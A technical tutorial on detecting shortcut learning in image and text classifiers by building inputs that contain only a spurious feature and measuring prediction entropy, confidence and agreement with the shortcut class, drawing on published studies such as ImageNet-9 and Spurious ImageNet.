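# Using prediction entropy and confidence to detect shortcut learning in neural classifiers

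## Shortcut learning and the probabilities a classifier outputs

A neural classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. Shortcut learning occurs when the network bases its output on a feature that tends to occur with the right class in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Testing such a network on more photographs of cows on grass would not reveal the problem. One way to look for it is to show the network an image in which the suspect feature is the only useful one, and examine how the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Whether this test makes sense depends on how the network produces those probabilities.

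### From an input to a probability

The last layer of a classifier with *C* classes produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. They can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher logit means a higher score for that class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit. If a network with three classes gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy, which counts only how often the predicted class is right, doesn't reflect the difference in confidence.

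Training usually works on the probabilities themselves. For each training example the procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct label *y* is just

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

and gradient descent then adjusts the weights of the network a little at a time to bring the average loss down. In the example above, if the first class is the right one, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. The loss contains the probability of the right label and nothing about which part of the input raised it. A cow recognised by its outline and a cow recognised by its grass lower the loss by the same amount, provided that $p_y$ is the same.

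The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of the correct class is $p_y - 1$. If an easy feature has already brought $p_y$ to 0.99, the magnitude of this derivative is a hundredth of its maximum, so the example does little to make the network learn anything else from the image. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues list cross-entropy among the causes of shortcut learning. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses information theory to argue that the loss does not encourage a network to account for every feature relevant to the class once some of them suffice.

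### Core and spurious features

Geirhos and colleagues show shortcut learning in a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. Their three-layer fully connected network used position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when position no longer predicted class.

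Shape is the core feature in this task, meaning the part of the input that determines the class as people intend it. Position is a spurious feature because it correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds, where the background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird and relevant if the aim is to classify its habitat. The survey also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model uses that correlation to decide. A dataset may therefore contain many spurious features that a given network does not use, so detecting shortcuts requires testing the network as well as inspecting the data.

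Some definitions are narrower. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious only if it carries information about the target during training that the core feature lacks, and stops doing so after deployment. That would exclude much of image recognition, as well as the stars and moons, where shape already determines the class and position adds no information. The broader definition is more useful here, but it doesn't explain why a network would use anything else when the core feature is sufficient by itself.

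### Why a network may rely on the spurious feature

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training set. With two classes, it is the probability that a guess from that feature alone is right. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

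To vary predictivity and availability separately, the researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They embedded both in a vector of 100 numbers and multiplied one embedding by a larger factor than the other, which made that feature more available. Then they compared the trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only the reliance on a feature beyond that of the optimal classifier. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. They still relied more on the shortcut when its predictivity was 0.85 and the core feature's was 0.9, provided the shortcut was amplified enough (by a factor of 64 in one setting). Deeper networks showed more of this bias.

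The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the larger object even when its colour was the less predictive feature. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy on images with the "wrong" background fell steeply as the background became more predictive in training. Shrinking the background or removing its colour partly restored accuracy.

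*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the terms predictivity and availability, but acknowledges that availability is much harder to define mathematically. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability for realistic datasets that amounts to how fast the network learns a feature. Availability also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken the position shortcut in their toy task. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Jacobsen and colleagues trained convolutional networks on digits with one added pixel whose location indicated the class, and the networks learned to depend on that pixel.

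A classifier can learn to rely on a shortcut even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this case with a linear model and two classes, coded +1 and −1. Each input consists of 300 numbers. The first is a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of training examples, scaled up by a factor of 10. The second is the label itself, so a model that used only this number would classify every example correctly. The rest are noise. The trained model got all 1,000 training examples right, but fewer than 40% of examples in a test set where the shortcut had the wrong sign 90% of the time.

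Their explanation relies on the margin, which is the label multiplied by the model's score, so a large margin means a confidently correct answer. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A unit of weight on the scaled-up shortcut produces ten times as much margin as a unit on the core feature, so using the shortcut keeps the weights smaller. The model then uses the noise to memorise the training examples on which the shortcut is wrong.

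If the shortcut had no exceptions in training, one could solve their set-up by hand, leaving out the noise. This calculation is not one of their experiments. The smallest weights that satisfy $10 w_s + w_c = 1$ are $w_s = 10/101$ and $w_c = 1/101$. The shortcut then supplies 100/101 of the score, or about 99%, and the core feature supplies about 1%, so deleting the core feature from such an input hardly changes the score.

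This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are relatively unbiased. The results probably differ because their two classes overlap. With overlapping classes, the loss has a single best solution, and the weights can undo any scaling of the inputs. When the classes separate perfectly, many solutions drive the loss to zero, and which one the model learns depends on the size of the weights. Clean images of digits are closer to the second case.

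A network's shortcut reliance, the degree to which its output depends on the spurious feature, may also change during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked a network as it learned to sort coloured digits into two classes. It learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later. Smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it.

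### Ten digits and ten patches

The running example from here on is a classifier of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, trained on images that each have a small coloured patch in one corner. Each digit has its own patch colour, so all the 3s have a blue patch and all the 7s have an orange one. The shape of the digit is the core feature and the colour of the patch is the spurious feature. The shortcut class for a colour is the class it was paired with in training, so the shortcut class for blue is 3. Since the pairing has no exceptions, both features have perfect predictivity, and a network could bring its training loss close to zero using either.

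Researchers have built several similar datasets. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on test images, where the shades were random. Without the squares, the same network scored 96% on test images. Their dataset, Decoy MNIST, is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025). The single-pixel version by Jacobsen and colleagues led to a higher error rate. Their ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel but still showed the complete digit.

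The closest match is an experiment by Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They also trained a network on digits with a class-coding pixel, then tested it on the digits, the pixel and both together. Trained on the full variety of handwriting, the network learned just the pixel. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to the variation among handwritten digits, which the pixel lacks. Size can't be the reason, because a pixel is about as small as a feature can get. When they restricted the training digits to very similar ones, the network learned the digits and ignored the pixel. At intermediate levels of variation, it did well with both features present and poorly with either one alone, so they conclude that it had learned a tangled combination of the two. Accuracy with both features present stayed high throughout, so it could not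 be used to tell which of these the network had learned.

The digit and the patch are separate parts of the image, so five kinds of test input are possible. The table shows the expected behavior of two extreme networks, one that depends only on the digit and one that depends only on the patch.

| Kind of input | Digit | Patch | Depends on digit alone | Depends on patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
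| Correlated | 3 | blue | predicts 3 | predicts 3 |
| Conflicting | 3 | orange | predicts 3 | predicts 7 |
| Core-only | 3 | none | predicts 3 | no basis for a class |
| Spurious-only | none | blue | no basis for a class | predicts 3 |
| Neutral | none | none | no basis for a class | no basis for a class |

A correlated test set repeats the pairing from training, so it cannot separate the two networks. A conflicting test set can, because the digit and the patch indicate different classes. The digit is still present, though, so if a network has learned something about both features, its answer will reflect whichever is stronger in that image. A core-only input shows whether the network can classify the digit without the patch, and a spurious-only input shows whether it can classify from the patch without the digit. The neutral input is the control for the spurious-only input. It has the same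 empty background, prepared in the same way, but no patch.

The test presents the network with a blue patch on an otherwise empty image. If the network ignores the patch, it has no evidence for any class, and one would expect it to spread its probability widely, with something like 0.1 on each of the ten digits. A network that relies on the patch should put most of its probability on 3, because the feature it used in training is still present. Confidence and prediction entropy both measure this spread. Confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities, while entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all ten have equal shares. High confidence and low entropy on spurious-only inputs are therefore signs of shortcut reliance, particularly if the most probable class is the shortcut class and the network does not favour that class on neutral inputs. Later sections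 qualify this interpretation, since the training set contained no image without a digit and the loss never set a target for one.

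## Making test inputs that contain only the spurious feature

For the digits with patches, a few lines of code can make a spurious-only input. This is harder for a photograph of a cow in a field, because the cow hides part of the grass. Removing the cow leaves a gap that must be filled, and whatever fills it causes much of the trouble with these inputs.

### A patch on a blank canvas

Synthetic composition draws the patch on a blank canvas with the size and background colour of the training images, using the same drawing code and preprocessing as in training. The ten colours give ten spurious-only inputs. If the patch varied in training, for instance in position or shade, it should vary here too, so that the result doesn't depend on a single image.

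The finished image contains no digit, but it also differs from the training images in other ways. For example, it is darker, and a network could plausibly assign any nearly black image to class 1 because a 1 has the least ink. If the patch has the colour paired with 1 in training, this prediction would look exactly like shortcut reliance.

Preprocessing can also distort the test inputs. Some pipelines standardise each image separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a 28 × 28 greyscale image with a black background, a patch of 16 white pixels and a digit that adds 100 more, the standard deviation of the pixels is about 0.36. Without the digit, it is about 0.14. After standardisation, the patch differs from the background by 7.1 standard deviations on the blank canvas, compared with 2.8 in training, so the network receives a patch two and a half times as strong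 as the one it learned from. The neutral input, a plain canvas, can't be standardised this way because its standard deviation is zero. Using a fixed mean and standard deviation from ordinary training images avoids both problems.

### Cutting the object out of a photograph

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, removed the objects from photographs in three different ways. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped part of it into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, and random guessing scores 11.1%. Its background-only versions are:

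- ONLY-BG-B, which has a black rectangle in place of the bounding box, the rectangle that an annotator drew around the object.
- ONLY-BG-T, which has background in place of the same rectangle. The researchers took the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the box, tiled the whole image with copies of it, and filled the box from the tiled image.
- NO-FG, in which only the object itself is black, along an outline found by the segmentation algorithm GrabCut.

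The researchers discarded images whose box covered more than 90% of the picture, since these would have become plain black rectangles. They also checked the test set by hand and removed images that still showed the class, which happens when a photograph contains two dogs and the annotator boxed only one. For NO-FG, they removed bad outlines by hand. They did not fill the gaps with a neural inpainting model, because a model that had learned that insects sit on flowers might paint an insect into the hole and so restore a core feature to an image that should have none.

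### A signal that exists and a signal that a network uses

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset and tested it on all the others. The table gives the accuracies in percent. ORIGINAL is the unedited dataset, and IN-9L is also unedited but contains about four times as many photographs. In ONLY-FG, the objects appear on a black background. In MIXED-RAND, they appear on backgrounds from random classes, so the background gives no information about the label.

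| Trained on | ONLY-BG-T | ONLY-BG-B | NO-FG | ORIGINAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLY-BG-T | 50.3 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 49.1 |
| ONLY-BG-B | 42.5 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 42.1 |
| NO-FG | 42.5 | 36.8 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| ORIGINAL | 40.5 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 86.0 |
| IN-9L | 43.6 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 96.3 |
| MIXED-RAND | 14.6 | 15.3 | 26.7 | 73.2 |
| ONLY-FG | 22.6 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 54.6 |

Networks trained on backgrounds alone classify 42% to 49% of ordinary photographs correctly, which the researchers summarize as around 40–50%, against 11% by chance. Because these networks had little except backgrounds to learn from, their accuracy measures how much information backgrounds carry about the class. It does not show whether a network that could have learned the object would use the background instead.

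A network trained on the ordinary photographs in ORIGINAL classifies 40.5% of the tiled backgrounds correctly, even though objects were always available during its training. Its margin above chance is about three quarters of that achieved by the network trained on tiled backgrounds. Training on MIXED-RAND instead, which should reduce reliance on backgrounds, lowers accuracy to 14.6%, so the test is sensitive to that change in training.

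Five networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes scored much lower on the tiled backgrounds, between 11.9% and 20.7%. Part of this gap could come from how predictions are scored. Only 370 of the 1,000 classes belong to the nine groups, and if a prediction outside them counts as an error, the chance level for these networks is below 11%.

Xiao and colleagues also measured background reliance with the object present. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class (MIXED-SAME) and onto one from a random class (MIXED-RAND). The BG-gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. A ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L scored 89.9% on MIXED-SAME and 75.6% on MIXED-RAND, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. The gap ranged from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on IN-9L and from 6 to 14 for those trained on the full ImageNet. Finer classes and more training data explained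 little of the difference between the two groups of networks, and the researchers left it an open question.

Accuracy on backgrounds alone can rise while the BG-gap falls. Among the five architectures trained on IN-9L, the one least accurate on ordinary photographs classified 41.5% of the tiled backgrounds correctly and had a BG-gap of 22.0 points. The most accurate one classified 45.7% correctly and had a gap of 13.0 points, so it was better at classifying from a background alone but less easily misled by one when the object was present. Inputs that contain only the spurious feature can't show how often that feature would override a visible object. Measuring that requires inputs in which the two conflict.

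Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions on the full image, on the object with a random background and on the tiled background. For about 35% of images, the network trained on ORIGINAL classified the full image correctly but failed once the background was random, so its correct predictions on these images depended on the original background. The researchers then searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that switched the prediction to the background's class.

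### When the hole has the shape of the object

Filling the strokes of a handwritten 3 with grey leaves its shape visible. A network that relies entirely on shape would still classify the image with high confidence, and the test would wrongly indicate shortcut reliance. This leakage of the core feature also occurs with the black silhouettes in NO-FG.

The table measures the silhouette's effect fairly directly. Backgrounds in MIXED-RAND don't help predict the class, and a network trained on it scores 15.3% when a black rectangle covers the object and 26.7% when the black region follows the object's outline. The network trained on IN-9L shows a larger difference, 34.0% against 55.8%, though some of this may come from the extra strip of background between the outline and the edge of the box. (The paper's text puts the difference at about 13 points, which fits a comparison with the tiled set better.)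 The silhouette probably also explains why the network trained on NO-FG reaches 70.9% on its own test set, far above the other two background-only networks.

A rectangle hides the object's shape but still shows its rough size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the network trained on ONLY-FG, where every image has a black background. It classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the chance level, so it seems to have used the size of the rectangle. Covering the same region in every image would remove this clue but would hide more of the background.

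Leakage is hard to notice in the predictions because the object and background in an ordinary photograph are associated with the same class. If a network predicts "fish" from a fish-shaped hole in blue water, either the hole or the water could be responsible. To find out which, one can paste the fish onto a background from another class, such as a lawn that usually appears with dogs, and then black out the fish. A prediction of "fish" now suggests that the network used the outline, while "dog" suggests that it used the lawn.

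### Photographs that never contained the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) collected natural photographs instead of using masks. Each photograph shows a spurious feature without the class, for example a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Before searching for photographs, the researchers had to find out which features ImageNet classifiers use.

They examined the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small deliberate changes in its input. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of the numbers in this layer plus a constant. For each class, the researchers collected the weighted numbers from all its training images and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these images differ most. The logit of class *k* for an image *x* then splits into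 one contribution per component:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

A large $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ means component *l* raises the class score for that image. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

To see what a component represents, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a small limit, to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. They needed the adversarially trained network because this procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary one. For each class, they did this for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose images gave the highest confidence in the class. A researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the largest contribution from the component, and heatmaps of the relevant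 regions. The component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and gave 337 spurious components, of which 322, from 230 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 of these features. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the 9 million photographs in the OpenImages dataset by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and selected from the highest-ranked. They kept a photograph if two people agreed that it showed the feature but not the class, and if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers still predicted the class.

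They then measured how well each classifier's predicted probability for a class separates real test images of that class from its 75 spurious-only photographs. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked real image gets a higher probability than a randomly picked spurious-only one. An AUC of 1 means that the two groups separate perfectly, and 0.5 means that the probability doesn't distinguish them. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.630 over the 100 classes. ConvNeXt-L, a much stronger convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset that includes some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, as separate classes. Subtracting the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits raised the ResNet-50's mean AUC to 0.763 and lowered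 its test accuracy by only 0.6 points.

An AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gave "hummingbird" a probability of 0.90 on every picture of a feeder without a hummingbird and 0.95 on every picture of a hummingbird, its AUC would be 1, even though its confidence on the feeder pictures would be strong evidence of a shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues warn that high AUC values should be interpreted carefully.

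Collected photographs typically suffer from selection bias. These images entered the dataset partly because classifiers got them wrong, so the share that a network misclassifies doesn't estimate how often feeders in general trigger "hummingbird". The images are better suited to comparing networks, preferably ones other than the four used to select them. The photographs can also show objects from other ImageNet classes, such as the bees in some of the feeder pictures. Water jets, a spurious feature for "fireboat", also occur in pictures of fountains, which are another class. In such images a network can be justifiably confident in a class other than the shortcut class.

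### Noise over the core region

Another option is to keep the whole image and add noise to the core features. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) provides masks of the core and spurious features in ImageNet images. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five neurons in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that contributed most to the class. Five crowd workers judged whether each neuron responded to the object itself or to something else, and 160 of the 1,160 neurons were labeled spurious. Each neuron's activation maps on the 65 images that activated it most served as soft masks, with values between 0 and 1. In a second study, a majority of workers agreed that the maps highlighted the same feature across the 65 images for 95% of the spurious neurons.

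With *m* as the mask of a feature and *z* as random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the edited image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. The accuracy that remains with noise on the core regions is what Singla and Feizi call spurious accuracy; core accuracy, with noise on the spurious regions, comes up later in comparing ImageNet models. They chose noise over black because standard ImageNet networks have not trained on images with black regions, so a fall in accuracy could come from the strange appearance alone.

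They also acknowledge that a soft mask may not cover the whole feature. A larger problem for an entropy test is that the noise is meant to preserve the content, and they used σ = 0.25 in many tests because the object is still recognisable at that level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, averaging over a block of 5 × 5 pixels reduces this noise from 0.25 to 0.05, and convolutional filters can do something close to averaging. Weak noise therefore leaves the core feature faint but usable, whereas very strong noise replaces the object with a grainy region unlike anything in training. It makes sense to try several values of σ and check whether confidence stays high as the object disappears.

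### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need a filler. It cuts the image into squares, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so one can leave out those that cover the object. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so it still needs a filler.

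*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ImageNet photographs, blacking out squares for a ResNet-50 and dropping tokens for a small vision transformer. As more squares were blacked out, the ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out. With a quarter of the image covered, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Retraining the ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out reduced the problem, but the test is then run on a different network from the one suspected of relying on a shortcut.

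Dropping every token that overlaps the core region produces a spurious-only input. This includes the tokens along the object's edge, because their squares are coarse and contain some of both features. The remaining tokens keep their position information, so the gap between them shows a rough outline of the object. In principle, a network could use that outline, as it could a black silhouette.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove only one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside. This locates influential regions, but the input still contains nearly the whole object. It can also miss a shortcut that covers several tokens. If the shortcut covers four, for example, the three that remain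 may keep the probability high.

Both procedures depend on knowing where the object is. Kang and colleagues excluded 11,221 of roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images because the object's bounding box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens, leaving little background to test. In other images, the box missed part of the object or enclosed only some of the plants in a field of rapeseed. But exact outlines may make little difference. Replacing boxes with outlines changed the scores by less than 0.05 in most cases on the 12,419 images that had outlines.

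### Giving a text classifier part of its input

In natural language inference, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The label is supposed to depend on how the two texts relate, so deleting the premise should remove the core feature. The deleted text doesn't need to be replaced with anything.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On SNLI, where crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, it reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets. On one of them, it reached 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both the premise and the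 hypothesis.

Like the networks trained on backgrounds, this classifier had no access to the core feature, so its accuracy shows that the hypotheses contain a usable signal, but not that a classifier trained on both texts uses it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still trains its hypothesis-only model separately, with a newer language model and a softmax over the three labels. The entropy of those probabilities would describe only the hypothesis-only model. Testing an existing classifier means giving it the hypothesis with an empty premise, which probably never appeared in its training data.

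A hypothesis is also not a purely spurious feature, because it is half of the pair that determines the label. Some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise, so a reader could sometimes guess the label from knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. To separate it from accidents of the dataset, they looked for words that give away the label by computing the share of each word's occurrences that fall under each label. A stricter spurious-only input would keep only those words.

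### Neutral inputs need the same edit

If a network assigns a photograph with a black rectangle to "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the rectangle could be the cause. Testing this requires a neutral input with the same rectangle, in the same colour, size and place, over a background that lacks the spurious feature. A plain grey image would not work because it has no rectangle. If the network favours the same class on the neutral input, the rectangle explains at least part of its confidence in the original prediction.

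Xiao and colleagues built this control into the BG-gap. Their ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet scored 96.2% on the unedited photographs (ORIGINAL), 82.3% on MIXED-SAME, where the new background comes from the right class, and 76.3% on the random backgrounds of MIXED-RAND. Accuracy therefore fell by 13.9 points before the background class changed. Rough edges from the cutting probably cause some of that loss, and the mismatch between an object and a background from another photograph may also contribute. Only the remaining 6.0 points reflect the change of background class, so comparing ORIGINAL directly with MIXED-RAND, a drop of 19.9 points, would overstate its effect.

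The same rule applies to the other edits. With noise, the neutral input gets noise of the same strength through the same mask. With a vision transformer, it loses tokens at the same positions. With text, it has the same empty premise and a hypothesis without the suspect words. Networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, but the two inputs in a matched pair are unfamiliar in much the same way. Collected photographs have no edit to repeat, so the closest match is a set of pictures from the same source with neither feature, such as gardens without feeders or hummingbirds, and it will only be approximate.

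## Calculating entropy, confidence and agreement with the shortcut

The digit classifier outputs ten probabilities for each test input, so one image per patch colour produces a hundred numbers. Entropy and confidence each reduce a set of ten probabilities to a single number that measures how concentrated they are. Neither depends on which digit has the highest probability, so the test also needs the agreement rate.

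### The entropy of one prediction

If a network assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ to *C* classes, its prediction entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \ln p_k$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Claude Shannon derived this formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) from three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. Splitting one choice into two successive choices should also leave the total unchanged, provided that the second choice counts only as often as it arises. Only multiples of this formula meet all three requirements, and picking a multiple amounts to picking a unit. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

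Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to ln *C*, when all *C* classes are equally likely. For ten digit classes, ln *C* is about 2.30 nats. Dividing entropy by ln *C* gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of classes. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) rescales its uncertainty values this way. Shannon called this ratio "relative entropy", but most authors now use that name for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

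The KL divergence from the uniform distribution *u*, which gives every class 1/*C*, contains the same information as the entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{1/C} = \sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \ln C \sum_k p_k = \ln C - H(p)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) gives the same derivation. Since ln *C* is fixed for a given task, reporting this divergence next to the entropy adds no evidence.

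Swapping *p* and *u* changes the result. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that the two orders correspond to different training penalties. For a network that gives one digit a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, KL(*p*‖*u*) is 2.22 nats and KL(*u*‖*p*) is 3.82 nats. KL(*u*‖*p*) grows without bound as the probability of any class approaches zero.

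### What confidence leaves out

Confidence lies between 1/*C* and 1. It is easier to interpret than entropy, but as the largest single probability it doesn't depend on how the network spreads the rest. Shannon's rule for splitting a choice shows exactly what is missing. Let *c* be the confidence and *q* the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

$$H(p) = \big[-c \ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c)\big] + (1-c)\,H(q)$$

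The bracketed term depends only on the confidence *c*. At *c* = 0.9 it is 0.33 nats, and the last term adds between 0 nats, if one other class has all the remaining probability, and 0.22 nats, if the other nine classes share it equally. At *c* = 0.5 the entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.79 nats.

Entropy and confidence can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose the patches for 3 and 8 have similar colours, and one network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of these digits when given either patch. Its entropy is 0.69 nats and its confidence is 0.5. A second network assigns 0.8 to the shortcut class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, so its entropy is 0.94 nats and its confidence is 0.8. The second network looks more reliant on the patch if judged by confidence, but less reliant if judged by entropy. The first network has narrowed ten digits down to two from the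 patch alone, which is hard to see from its confidence of 0.5.

In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024) trained a classifier to predict attributes such as blond hair from one small square of a face photograph. To measure its confidence, they considered the largest probability, the margin between the two largest, and the entropy. They mainly used entropy because it reflects the whole distribution, though they conceded that it is harder to interpret. As printed, their "negative entropy score" is ordinary entropy, so larger values mean less confidence. Comparing such scores across papers therefore requires checking the sign.

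Both measures also become insensitive near certainty. The derivative of the entropy with respect to logit $z_i$, which Pereyra and colleagues give, is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\ln p_i - H)$$

With ten classes, if the top class has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the derivative of entropy with respect to the top logit is about −0.40. At probability 0.999, it is about −0.009. Two very confident networks can therefore have nearly the same entropy but very different logits, so it makes sense to compare the logits directly in that range. Dividing all logits by a temperature also changes entropy and confidence, as discussed in the section on other causes of low entropy.

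### Which class the network predicts

Reordering the probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged. A network that responds to a blue patch with 0.9 on 3 has the same entropy and confidence as one that responds with 0.9 on 7, although only the first has reproduced the pairing from training. The agreement rate separates them. For *N* spurious-only inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, where $s(x_i)$ is the shortcut class of the patch in $x_i$, it is

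$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k\, p_k(x_i) = s(x_i)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the predicted class is the shortcut class and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't measure how much probability the network assigns to that class. A prediction with 0.11 on the shortcut class and slightly less on each of the others counts as much as one with 0.99. The mean probability of the shortcut class is also useful because it reflects both which class the network predicts and how strongly.

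An agreement rate needs a baseline because a network that ignores colour can still agree with the shortcut on some inputs. With ten equally common colours, each paired with a different digit, a network that always predicts 7 agrees on 10% of inputs. If 30% of the test images had the patch colour paired with 7, the same network would agree on 30%. Using equal numbers of each colour, or averaging the rates for the separate colours, keeps this network's rate at 10%.

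Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a similar rate for text classifiers, with a control. The spurious feature might be the word "never", which in a large natural language inference dataset tends to go with the label "contradiction". They take texts that contain the word but have a different correct label, and count how often the classifier predicts "contradiction" anyway. They then test whether this rate is higher than the rate on texts without the word. The texts still contain their core features, so this is agreement on conflicting inputs and not on spurious-only ones. (The background-follow rate, which comes up in the comparison of training methods, is a published agreement rate for images.)

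Ravuru and Srivastava treat a raised rate only as a first screen, because texts with the suspect word may differ from the rest in other ways. They then have a language model edit the feature out of each text while keeping the meaning, and check whether the probability of the associated label falls. Of ten features found in the data, nine passed this check for one network, BERT, and six for another, RoBERTa. For the digits, comparing the spurious-only input with its neutral input provides the same check.

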